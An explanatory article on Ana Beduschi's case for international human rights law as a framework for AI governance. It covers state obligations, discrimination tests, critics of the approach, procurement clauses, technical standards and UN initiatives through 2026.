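# Ana Beduschi on human rights law as a framework for AI governance

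## Who is Ana Beduschi, and what does human rights law require?

Ana Beduschi is a professor of law at the University of Exeter in England. She argues that international human rights law should be central to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to control how AI is made and used. International human rights law consists of the treaties, and the rulings and practice built on them, that oblige states to respect and secure the rights of people within their jurisdiction. Her main statement of this argument is a five-page research brief, *Human Rights and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published in February 2020. In it, she welcomes the ethics principles that companies, governments and others have issued for AI, but argues that binding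 human rights law must accompany them.

Beduschi studied law in Brazil and France, qualified as an attorney in São Paulo in 2001 and received her doctorate from the University of Montpellier 1 in 2011. She has taught at the University of Exeter since 2012. Exeter's *Professor Ana Beduschi* page lists her as a full professor with a personal chair, and she was still on the law school's staff list in April 2026. Her fields are human rights law, technology, and migration and refugee law. She came to AI through her work on migrants' rights and later wrote about AI in humanitarian action.

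The brief grew out of a three-month visiting fellowship in Geneva in the autumn of 2019. In an interview at the start of her stay, the Geneva Academy's *Our New Visiting Fellow* (2019), Beduschi said she was studying how AI affects, for better and worse, the obligations of states under international human rights law. She planned to concentrate on privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and due process. She gave the example of predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. A well-designed tool could help the police direct their efforts and so protect people's lives, she said, while a badly designed one could lead to discrimination by race, ethnicity or gender.

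### The treaties and the bodies that interpret them

Modern human rights law begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so states gave its contents legal force by drafting and joining treaties. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, counts nine of these as core treaties. Two, both from 1966, are general in scope: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression among other rights, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The other seven cover racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, enforced disappearance, and the rights of children, migrant workers and persons with disabilities. A treaty binds only the states that are party to it.

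Regional conventions protect many of the same rights as UN treaties. The main ones are the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981). A European government must often protect the same right, such as privacy, under both the European Convention and a UN treaty.

The European and Inter-American courts of human rights rule on alleged breaches, and their judgments bind the state concerned. The UN treaties rely instead on committees of independent experts, who review reports from governments, consider individual complaints where the state has accepted that procedure, and publish general comments or general recommendations on how to read the treaty. Moeckli (2020), in *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36*, describes the general recommendations of the UN's racial discrimination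 committee as authoritative guidance for states. Such guidance carries weight with courts and governments, but only the treaty itself is binding, and governments sometimes dispute a committee's reading of it.

### Who owes what to whom

*General Comment No. 31* (2004) is the most useful short account of states' duties. It was written by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and it explains article 2, the Covenant's clause on general obligations. The Covenant contains most of the rights that Beduschi set out to study. Individuals hold these rights, and the state as a whole owes them the corresponding duties, through its legislature, courts and executive at national, regional and local level. A government cannot excuse a violation by saying that another branch of the state committed it or that domestic law allowed it.

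A state owes these duties to the people within its jurisdiction, which here roughly means the people for whose treatment it must answer. They include everyone in its territory, including asylum seekers and stateless people, and anyone abroad who is within its "power or effective control". Beduschi (2018), in *The Big Data of International Migration*, distinguishes two kinds of control abroad in the case law. A state may effectively control an area outside its borders, as an occupying army does, or its agents may have authority and control over a particular person, as when soldiers hold a prisoner in another country. Both involve physical control over land or people, so they fit less easily when an agency at home uses data to profile somebody on another continent.

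Within its jurisdiction, a state has negative obligations to refrain from violating rights and positive obligations to act to secure them, including against harm by private parties. Human rights lawyers also speak of duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. Beduschi classifies the duty to respect rights as a negative obligation, and the duties to protect people from others and to fulfil rights by helping people enjoy them as positive obligations.

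States could not meet their positive obligations if they had to guarantee that nobody came to harm. Beduschi therefore treats the duty to protect life as one of conduct, not result, citing the European Court's judgment in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). The judges held that the duty must not put an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, because people are unpredictable and police resources are limited. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of harm by private actors in general. A state may breach the Covenant if it permits such harm, or if it fails to take appropriate measures or exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it, but the harm alone does not put the state in breach.

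For Beduschi, human rights law can give states a reason to use technology as well as to restrict it. Her 2018 article argued that governments may have a positive obligation to analyse available data to find and help migrants at risk of drowning, ill-treatment or trafficking.

When a state violates a right, article 2 obliges it to provide an accessible and effective remedy. According to the Committee, the authorities must investigate promptly and thoroughly through independent and impartial bodies, end any continuing violation and make reparation to the victim. Reparation generally includes compensation, and may also include a public apology or a change in the law. The state must also act to prevent the violation from recurring. Failure to investigate can be a separate breach of the Covenant.

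### A police force and a crime-prediction tool

Suppose a city police force buys a program from a private company. The program uses records of past crimes and arrests to produce a daily list of people for officers to watch. An officer stops and searches a man because his name is on the list, and finds nothing.

The man is in the state's territory, so he is within its jurisdiction. The police force is a local public authority, so the state is responsible for the force's actions. The company's part in drawing up the list does not change this, because the force chose to buy the program and the officer acted on it.

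The state's negative obligations forbid the police force to detain the man arbitrarily, interfere unlawfully with his privacy when compiling and using data about him, or discriminate against him. In *General recommendation No. 36* (2020), which deals with this kind of policing, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination accepted that AI can make some decisions more effective, but saw "a real risk of algorithmic bias" in law enforcement and possibly very serious consequences for victims. It defines racial profiling as police "relying, to any degree" on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin to decide whom to investigate or whether someone is involved in crime. A program that gives ethnicity even a small weight in choosing whom to investigate would fall within that definition.

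The positive obligations begin before the search. According to the racial discrimination committee, states must review their laws and policies to ensure that profiling does not happen, and take measures to prevent public bodies, including local ones, from practising it. After the search, the legal system must give the man an effective way to claim that he was profiled, have the practice stopped and seek reparation. This will often be harder with software than with a prejudiced officer, because he may not know that a program put his name forward, let alone how. The committee also encourages states to consider ways for groups to enforce their rights together, because profiling regularly affects many members of the same group.

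The state also has a positive obligation to take reasonable steps to protect the city's residents from violent crime, and a program that helped could be one of those steps. But this is a duty of conduct, and states have some freedom in how they meet it, so residents could not ordinarily demand this particular program.

The company is in a different position because only states are parties to the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee states that the Covenant's obligations bind states and have no "direct horizontal effect" in international law, which means that one private party cannot enforce them against another. The man could bring a complaint to the Committee against the state, if the state has accepted the procedure and he has first tried the remedies at home, but not against the company. For a claim against the company, he would have to rely on national law, such as the law on data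 protection or equal treatment. If national law doesn't protect him, the state may itself be in breach of the Covenant, since the Committee requires states to protect privacy by law against interference by private parties as well.

National courts are nonetheless examining companies' conduct in human rights terms more often, as the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa observes in a chapter summarised in the International Law Reporter's *Rachovitsa* (2026). Such cases can give victims a practical way to pursue the company, but this depends on the country they live in.

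### Direct, indirect and intersectional discrimination

It is not always obvious from the police program's design whether it discriminates. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a characteristic the law protects, such as race, sex or religion. If the program scored people higher for belonging to an ethnic minority, that would be a clear example.

Indirect discrimination arises when a rule or practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective and reasonable justification. The program could have this effect even if it contained no data on ethnicity. If officers have searched one neighbourhood more than others for years, they will have recorded more offences there, and a program that learns from those records will send officers back there. The UN Human Rights Council, the main human rights body made up of governments,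 has noted with concern that certain predictive algorithms are likely to result in discrimination when the data are not representative. The discrimination need not be intentional, and the racial discrimination committee has long asked states to avoid measures that discriminate "in purpose or effect".

Intersectional discrimination occurs when two or more characteristics combine to produce a disadvantage, as they can for young men from a particular minority. Testing for each characteristic separately can miss it. For example, a program could flag one in ten people in each ethnic group and one in ten in each age group, yet flag young members of one minority at nearly twice that rate if it flagged older members far less.

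### When a state may limit a right

A state may limit most rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, without violating them if it meets certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee requires the state to show that the relevant treaty provision permits the limit and that the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The limit may never destroy the essence of the right. The prohibitions of torture and slavery are absolute, as Beduschi notes in her 2018 article, and no emergency or public benefit can justify breaking them.

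Courts usually turn these conditions into a series of questions, which can be put to the police program's use of personal data:

- **Is it lawful?** A law that people can read and understand must allow the police to collect and analyse these data. An internal decision to buy the software would not be enough.
- **Does it have a legitimate aim?** Preventing crime is one, so this is rarely where a state loses.
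- **Is it necessary?** The police need evidence that the program helps, and that a less intrusive method would not do as well. If it forecasts no better than the crime maps they already have, the interference fails here.
- **Is it proportionate?** The gain must justify the burden on the people affected. A modest fall in bicycle theft would hardly justify tracking the movements of every resident.

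These questions are definite enough for a government to answer before it deploys a system, but they do not produce a score. Judges have to weigh different kinds of considerations, and the European Court often leaves national authorities some latitude, which it calls a margin of appreciation. Two courts could therefore reach different results on the same program.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The treaties do not bind the company that sold the program, so the UN has a separate text for businesses, the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The Principles put into practical form a framework that John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, proposed in 2008 after three years of research and consultation. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously welcomed the framework and endorsed the Principles on 16 June 2011. Under the first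 of their three pillars, the state duty to protect, states must prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by businesses, using a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. States keep their own obligations when they contract out a public service. Under the second pillar, the corporate responsibility to respect, every business, whatever its size, should avoid harming human rights and use human rights due diligence to find and address the harm it is involved in. The third pillar is access to remedy for victims. A software company should therefore look into the effects of its crime-prediction tool even if the police and the government do not ask it to. But the Principles create no new obligations in international law, so whether anyone can take the company to court for failing to do so depends largely on national law.

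## Why does she think ethics principles are not enough?

Beduschi's brief appeared while companies, governments and professional bodies were issuing many ethics principles for AI. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) cites a count of 167 statements by April 2020.

In the brief's introduction, which Digital Watch's *Human rights and the governance of artificial intelligence* (2020) reproduces, Beduschi describes AI broadly, as systems that analyse their environment and act with "some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. Her examples include everyday uses such as fraud alerts and virtual assistants, as well as policing, court decisions, border security and the military, where the state is usually the user and owes human rights duties directly.

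She then names three risks, beginning with biased data. A hiring tool that learns from past CVs, most of them from men, can end up favouring men because it looks for features that the successful CVs share, and some of those features will be more common among men. As with the crime-prediction program, leaving the protected characteristic out of the data may not prevent indirect discrimination.

The second risk is that AI can infer sensitive traits from personal data. If a company has enough other people's records for comparison, its program may infer a woman's health from what she buys, even if she has told the company nothing about it. Consenting to data collection gives her little protection because she cannot know what the company will learn from the data.

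The third risk is opacity, and Beduschi's example is parole. A prisoner denied parole because of a program's assessment can hardly contest it without knowing how the program reached it. Her remarks on explaining AI decisions date from early 2020. By late 2026, many systems write out reasons for their answers and researchers can trace part of what happens inside a model, but neither gives the prisoner a reliable explanation of his assessment.

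Beduschi holds that people have the same rights online as offline, a position the UN Human Rights Council has taken since 2012. She picks out privacy, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, non-discrimination and due process. Three of these closely match her three risks: the hiring tool may discriminate, the inference intrudes on privacy, and the unexplained parole decision denies due process. Other uses of AI, such as software that removes posts or identifies people at a demonstration, can affect freedom of expression and assembly.

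Beduschi spends only a few sentences comparing human rights law with ethics initiatives, which she calls valuable but incomplete because they are not binding and the law is. She describes the law as "equally, if not more important" in the brief's key messages, but only as "equally important" in the body. In the Geneva Academy's *New Models of Governance Must Address the Human Rights Challenges* (2020), the notice that announced the brief, she says more mildly that the law "should also be taken into consideration". The law's binding force is a good reason to include it, but to rank it above ethics, she would also have to show that it deals better with the harm AI does. For that, the brief relies on a longer article by three other lawyers.

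### What a legal framework adds

Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng published *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* in 2019 in response to proposals for making algorithms accountable. Most of these proposals asked for transparency about how a program works and when an organisation uses it. The three agree that transparency is necessary, but a person who understands exactly how a program works may still not know whether its effect on her is unlawful, who should have prevented it or what she can claim.

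The first contribution of human rights law is a definition of harm. Writers on algorithms use "bias" to mean statistical error, unlawful discrimination or unfairness in general, so a company that promises to avoid bias can choose which meaning to adopt. Human rights law has tests for direct and indirect discrimination that courts have applied for decades. It also covers more than discrimination. If engineers removed every ethnic disparity from a sentencing tool, a court would still have to ask whether its use was compatible with the rights to liberty and a fair trial.

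The law also assigns duties from the first design of a system to its daily use. For a crime-prediction program sold to a police force, McGregor, Murray and Ng say the developer should assess the risks while it can still change the design, and tell buyers what the program is for, what data it needs and how accurate it is. The police should then make their own assessment and keep monitoring the results. If they bought the program to decide where to patrol and later use it to decide whom to stop, they must assess it again. Whichever party fails to do its part is responsible. This division is harder to apply in practice than to describe, since the treaties do not bind the company, and McGregor, Murray and Ng themselves describe how hard it is to trace a fault through several interacting algorithms from different suppliers.

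Engineers who discover a biased program usually try to fix it, which helps people it assesses later but not those it has already harmed. Human rights law also entitles those already harmed to reparation. McGregor, Murray and Ng add that courts may have to hear people who suspect that an algorithm has harmed them but cannot prove it, because the organisation they are complaining about often holds the evidence.

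The framework leads McGregor, Murray and Ng to rule out some uses of AI altogether, including one that bears on Beduschi's worry about inference. Researchers at Stanford University tested whether a neural network could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site, and reported that it was more accurate than human judges. They said they wanted to warn the public. McGregor, Murray and Ng respond that human rights law leaves it to each person to identify their own orientation. An official therefore may not decide it for someone else, or use software to do so, however accurate the software is.

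They also hold that an algorithm may never alone decide a sentence, bail or parole. The right to liberty requires reasons specific to the prisoner, whereas a risk score is based on how people with similar records have behaved. Parole boards generalise from past cases too, but they can at least notice something that sets this prisoner apart, even if no earlier case had it.

McGregor, Murray and Ng use *State v. Loomis* (2016) to show that a human decision-maker is not always much of a safeguard. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Its developer kept the weighting of the factors secret, so the defendant could check the data about himself but not the calculation. The court required that judges be told of doubts about the tool's accuracy and its treatment of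 minorities. McGregor, Murray and Ng find this inadequate. A judge who knows that a score may be biased still does not know how far to discount it, and may hesitate to overrule it for fear of blame if the offender commits another crime.

They do not accept unpredictability as an excuse either. An authority that deploys a system knowing that it cannot foresee the effects may bear more responsibility for that reason.

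Kate Jones's *AI Governance and Human Rights* (2023), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, is the fullest defence of the human rights position, yet it accepts that ethics is not redundant. Jones credits ethics with much of the pioneering work on AI governance, but points out that it is a branch of philosophy with many competing versions, and that no court awards a remedy for breach of an ethics principle. She compares the popularity of AI ethics to that of human rights in the 1940s, when almost everyone supported the idea but had not yet agreed on its content. Agreement took years of drafting and political compromise, and she sees no evidence that a universal code of AI ethics would be easier to agree on.

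### Are the norms definite enough?

The critics discussed here address the general case for human rights law in AI governance, not Beduschi's brief in particular. Su cites Beduschi, but for an article on migration management.

Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, sympathises with the human rights approach but finds the law very unclear. When Lane wrote, no human rights treaty mentioned AI and no international court had ruled on it. The UN's expert committees had only begun to comment, and the children's rights committee's 2021 guidance on the digital environment explicitly mentions AI only once. Lane examined 99 laws, guidelines and policies, and found that the binding ones dealt almost exclusively with privacy and data protection and gave little guidance on the rights to health, education or food.

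Lane found that some ethics documents explain how to achieve transparency and accountability in more detail than the human rights texts do, which is a particular problem for Beduschi's comparison. These documents call for audits, explainable models, staff training and a named person who answers for the system. A developer looking for instructions would sometimes find the ethics principles more useful.

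Chatham House answers the charge that human rights law is vague by pointing to its settled method for weighing competing interests, the test of lawfulness, necessity and proportionality. Judges have adapted this method to new technology before, for example when the European Court of Human Rights devised tests for the bulk interception of online communications. Ethics principles are hardly more precise than human rights law. Su cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's count of at least 21 definitions of fairness, and argues that decades of litigation and debate have at least narrowed the range of meanings that human rights lawyers can give such words.

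This reply shows that judges can reach a decision, but it doesn't help a developer predict what they will decide, which is Lane's complaint. For example, many campaign groups say that human rights law forbids facial recognition outright, while Chatham House thinks the law permits a properly limited system where there are good reasons of safety or security. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London found that the South Wales police had violated human rights and data protection law in using the technology, but it did not stop all such use.

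Courts can be firmer about a particular system. In February 2020, the month of Beduschi's brief, a court in The Hague held that the Dutch law behind SyRI, a program for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private life. Philip Alston, a UN expert on poverty, had also raised the rights to social security and non-discrimination, but the court based its judgment mainly on privacy. The law can therefore give definite answers, but often only after a case about one system, and more readily on privacy than on other rights.

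Lane nevertheless concludes that governments should take a human rights approach, because human rights standards are internationally agreed, provide ways to hold somebody to account, and include at least soft law for businesses. She suggests that human rights lawyers borrow the practical detail from the ethics documents. That suggestion fits Beduschi's phrase "equally important" better than Beduschi's "if not more".

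### Too Western, too individualistic, too abstract?

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha addressed these older complaints about human rights in a 2020 paper, *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance*. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she answers the first by pointing to the international diplomacy that produced the Universal Declaration. This answer is somewhat weak, because much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule when the Declaration was adopted in 1948. Later ratifications are better evidence. Every state has joined at least some of the core human rights treaties, as Chatham House notes, and governments have some discretion in applying most rights.

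Ethics principles do worse in this respect. Su cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines in which African and Latin American countries were not represented. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), a commentary in *Philosophy and Technology*, argues that the human rights approach must itself take account of cultural values, for philosophical and practical reasons. A defender of Beduschi could accept this as a way to improve the approach.

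Smuha responds to the objection about individualism by saying that society gains when its members are free, healthy and educated, and that most rights already allow limits for the good of others. Su takes the objection further, arguing that a man who sues the police over facial recognition may win a ruling on his own privacy without affecting the trade in personal data that made the technology so common. Likewise, a claimant who challenges an automated welfare decision may get her benefit back without anyone asking why the government automated its welfare system. Su also cites studies which found that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to benefit the middle and upper classes.

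Su also offers a partial answer. The European Court has sometimes required states to change their institutions, notably over the right to life and the prohibition of torture. Canadian privacy regulators ruled in 2021 that Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the internet, had engaged in mass surveillance. But they were applying Canadian privacy statutes, so the ruling is better evidence for strong national law than for international human rights law.

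Smuha regards abstraction as an advantage because a broad principle can cover a technology that nobody foresaw, and repeated use gradually turns it into firmer rules. Until then, though, different courts may apply it unevenly. She concedes that human rights give AI governance a direction but not the practical mechanisms, and she wants engineers and lawyers to learn enough of each other's fields to develop those mechanisms together.

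### Binding but hard to enforce

Beduschi's case for human rights law depends on it being binding, but Su doubts how much that achieves. Su writes that outside regional systems such as the European one, international bodies can do little more than stigmatise an offender. Her example is SenseNets, a Chinese company whose facial recognition products have been used to monitor Uighurs in Xinjiang. China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and victims in Xinjiang have no clear legal remedy. They can only hope that public opinion abroad will turn against the technology.

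Chatham House lists what is available elsewhere: national courts, regional courts, UN reviews of every member state and pressure from campaigners. In a country with independent judges, these provide far more than any ethics code, but without such judges a victim may get as little from the law as from a statement of principles. The difference Beduschi draws between law and ethics is therefore greatest in countries that already enforce rights fairly well.

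Su also worries that companies could adopt the language of human rights as easily as they have adopted that of ethics. Facebook commissioned an assessment of its effects on human rights in Myanmar after a UN investigation found that the company had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. The researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal later concluded that the assessment had not adequately examined the most important effects. A company can use such a document to defend itself against the people it has harmed. Relying on human rights law would then be, in Su's words, "arguably as weak as relying on self-adopted ethics codes".

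Latonero and Agarwal want better assessments that include both technical and social analysis. Su still sees a use for the law, and considers national law informed by human rights superior to a system that companies run on their own ethics. Her objection applies mainly to voluntary human rights commitments, which Beduschi's argument does not cover because it is based on binding law.

### Gaps in the existing rights

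Another criticism is that human rights law would miss some of what is new about AI even if governments fully enforced it. Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, held consultations on this question with several institutions, including the Geneva Academy, which had published Beduschi's brief. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), which resulted from these consultations, Shany accepts that existing rights to equality and privacy apply to AI, but he finds most international documents on AI and human rights either too general to guide conduct or too technical to express universal rights.

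Some interests don't fit well under the existing treaties. People may want to know whether they are talking to a machine, or to have a human decide their claim for benefits. They may want human contact in medical treatment or elderly care, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The treaties forbid arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy, and courts must give reasons for their judgments, but these rules fall well short of a general right to an explanation or a human decision. Shany would rather have states and others draft an AI bill of rights than leave judges and committees to stretch old provisions to cover every new case.

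Chatham House thinks existing provisions can be applied more broadly. If authorities must give people reasons for a decision, let them contest it and provide a remedy, those duties may already require explainability and human involvement. The paper warns against casually replacing or adding to rights that judges have interpreted for many years. However, it also says human rights law is necessary but not sufficient for governing AI, and calls it a baseline to which new rights or ethical safeguards might be added.

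The disagreement is therefore partly about method. Shany recommends starting with soft law, since states are unlikely to agree quickly on a treaty. This is a drawback for anyone who shares Beduschi's reasons, because until it became treaty or customary law, his bill of rights would be no more binding than the ethics principles she found incomplete. However, it would be written in terms that courts and UN committees already use, which might make it easier for them to adopt.

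Sue Anne Teo, another legal scholar, argued in 2025 that AI unsettles assumptions behind human rights law, including that a victim can recognise a violation and complain about it. A prisoner who has been beaten knows what happened and roughly who did it, but a woman whom a hiring program never showed to an employer may not know that there was a decision. Shany similarly argues that enforcement procedures that wait for an individual victim to come forward are largely ineffective, because AI often does small, hidden harms to many people.

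In 2019, McGregor, Murray and Ng proposed that independent bodies with technical staff inspect systems before and during use, so that protection would not depend on a complaint. States can create such bodies under their existing duty to prevent violations, so no new right is needed. But inspectors can only look for harms that someone has defined, and people have barely begun to define manipulation or the loss of human contact.

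## What did she propose besides legislation, and what came of it?

Beduschi's brief also proposes four measures that do not depend on new legislation. It says governments should attach conditions when they buy AI, technical standards should include human rights rules, the UN should coordinate AI governance, and engineers should learn human rights law. All four would apply human rights law while people are still designing or choosing a system, not only after a victim complains. Governments and UN bodies have since taken up each subject, though no evidence links their actions to her brief.

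### Conditions in public contracts

Beduschi proposes that public authorities buying software require suppliers to respect human rights and test their products for discrimination. Authorities can set these terms without waiting for new legislation. The proposal is consistent with the UN Guiding Principles, under which states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with. Unlike human rights treaties, a contract also binds the supplier directly.

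An invented example shows why the wording of such a contract matters. A city council is considering a tool that screens CVs, and tries it on 400 past applicants, 100 from each of four groups. The tool shortlists 120 of them:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Minority | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All applicants | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

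Men and women pass at the same rate, and so do white and minority applicants, so a supplier who tested by sex and then by ethnicity could truthfully report no difference. Yet white women and minority men reach the shortlist twice as often as white men and minority women, and only a test of the four combined groups shows this. The gap would not prove intersectional discrimination, since the groups might differ in a qualification the job requires, but the council would have good reason to ask why it exists. If the contract asked only for "a test for bias", the supplier could stop before finding the gap. New York City has been more specific since 2023, requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit that compares selection rates by sex, by ethnicity and by the two together.

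Combined tests need many applicants. If the council also separated people by disability and by three age bands, it would have 24 groups averaging fewer than 17 people. If just two decisions in a group had gone the other way, its pass rate would change by about 12 percentage points, so chance could easily look like bias, or hide it. The council would also need to know each applicant's ethnicity and disability, which data protection law treats as sensitive and which some people prefer not to disclose.

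Cost is another obstacle. In a 2021 paper, Beduschi and Isabel Ebert, a researcher on business and human rights, cautioned that public buyers often put cost first. Thorough testing raises the price, so a supplier competing on price has little reason to offer it. The department that wants the tool may also check the test results, and it may lack the staff to do so properly.

Ready-made clauses can save a small authority some of this work. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts, which public bodies can choose whether to use. The full version, for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, requires the supplier to manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. A lighter version covers other AI systems.

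Private companies could make the same demands of their suppliers, but few seem to. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, says the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of independent experts, found that businesses largely buy and use AI without human rights due diligence. They therefore risk biased decisions, exploitative surveillance of workers and manipulation of consumers. The group also found that courts increasingly recognise these concerns, but existing remedy mechanisms lack resources.

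Governments can also use contracts to pursue different values. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for its model's removal. The order shows that procurement can put real pressure on AI companies, but also that a human rights clause may last only as long as the government that wants it, unless legislation requires it.

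### Human rights in technical standards

Beduschi proposes that states, industry, civil society and academics write technical standards for AI together in a global body, and include human rights rules in them. A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to make or test something, and it can shape a whole industry, whereas a contract binds only one supplier. Her model is the internet, where computers all over the world can exchange data because their makers follow the same protocols, although no treaty obliges them to. If AI developers everywhere followed one standard, their products might respect the same rights wherever they were sold.

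Engineers have built some protection for the right to privacy into the internet's protocols. In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by American and British agencies. The following year, the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes many of the protocols, resolved to treat pervasive monitoring as an attack that designers should counter where they can. Encryption has since become far more common, and it protects people's privacy even where their government does not.

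The analogy works less well for most other rights. A computer that departs from a protocol usually cannot connect, so its maker has a selfish reason to comply. But a hiring tool that discriminates still produces a shortlist, so its maker may lose nothing. Engineers can also check definitively whether a device follows a protocol, whereas whether an AI system is proportionate depends on who uses it, on whom and why. The same facial recognition program may be harmless for unlocking a phone and unlawful for identifying people at a demonstration.

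In *Governance of Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (2022), a short article for the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Beduschi argued that human rights should be central to companies' self-regulation and the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as well as to legislation. She thought the debate had concentrated too much on data privacy and wanted all three to look beyond it. She praised the UN Human Rights Council for ordering a consultation on human rights and technical standard-setting. The UN human rights office's 2023 report on that subject described high barriers to taking part: meetings go on for years, membership and travel cost money, and the discussions require technical knowledge. Large companies can pay engineers to attend, but few human rights groups can. A global body like the one Beduschi proposes would therefore have to pay for civil society groups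 to take part.

The EU is trying something similar on a regional scale. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Once the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal, they become harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready.

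The presumption gives the drafters considerable power over rights. The Act requires the developer of a high-risk hiring tool to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not specify which groups to compare or how large a gap matters. If a harmonised standard required only separate tests by sex and by ethnicity, the CV-screening tool in the example would pass, and its developer could claim the presumption.

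The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They expected the standards to contain much of the real rule-making, and doubted that the bodies writing them had the experience to deal with fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards organisations, and no parliament votes on what they produce. Standards usually cost money to read. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that two non-profit groups must have free access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and people have an interest in knowing the law.

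As a partial safeguard, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. Elected politicians at least supervise the Commission. But the objection also applies to Beduschi's global body, which would have no parliament above it. Standards seem best suited to matters that engineers can measure or document, such as which groups to test and what records to keep. Legislatures and courts should decide whether the police should have a system at all.

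### Coordination by the United Nations

Beduschi wants the UN to coordinate the many bodies that write rules for AI, with its human rights office in the lead. In her 2022 article she suggested Geneva as the meeting place because diplomats, international organisations and campaign groups already work there. She also called there for a continuing effort that would include academics and companies as well.

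In Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly has since created two institutions for AI, an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither is part of the UN human rights office. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!. Until then, governments had mostly discussed AI in national, regional or more exclusive settings such as the G7. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

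The panel released its preliminary report at the meeting. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say the panel presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They see the two institutions as a sign of growing international agreement on governing AI through human rights. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had proposed an international panel.

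The governments' statements at the Dialogue suggest less agreement. The three scholars at EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights in their statements either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. A government can leave human rights out of a short statement without opposing them, but the omissions suggest that many governments had other priorities. Access to AI technology came up most consistently, and the three scholars think the Dialogue could produce real commitments there.

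Before the meeting, the Institute for Human Rights and Business had asked for more. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* called for measurable commitments and for recognition that the most important AI companies cannot meet their responsibilities through voluntary self-regulation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for building countries' AI capacity and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these gives the UN power over companies. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* also criticises the Dialogue and the panel for leaving significant gaps on military and surveillance uses, where the danger to rights is among the greatest.

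The human rights office has meanwhile worked out what existing law requires. In 2021, it recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law, and suspend the sale and use of those that pose a high risk to rights. In June 2026, it published a study of states' obligations at every stage of an AI system's life. Human rights due diligence is the study's basic concept, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page. That September, the office's head, Volker Türk, went well beyond the risks in Beduschi's brief. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported for the Third World Network that Türk told the Human Rights Council that unchecked advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" and called for "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety.

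On 6 October 2026, the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, on AI and human rights, without a vote. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany, who advocates an AI bill of rights, calls it the Council's first detailed resolution on AI alone. The Council had passed resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025.

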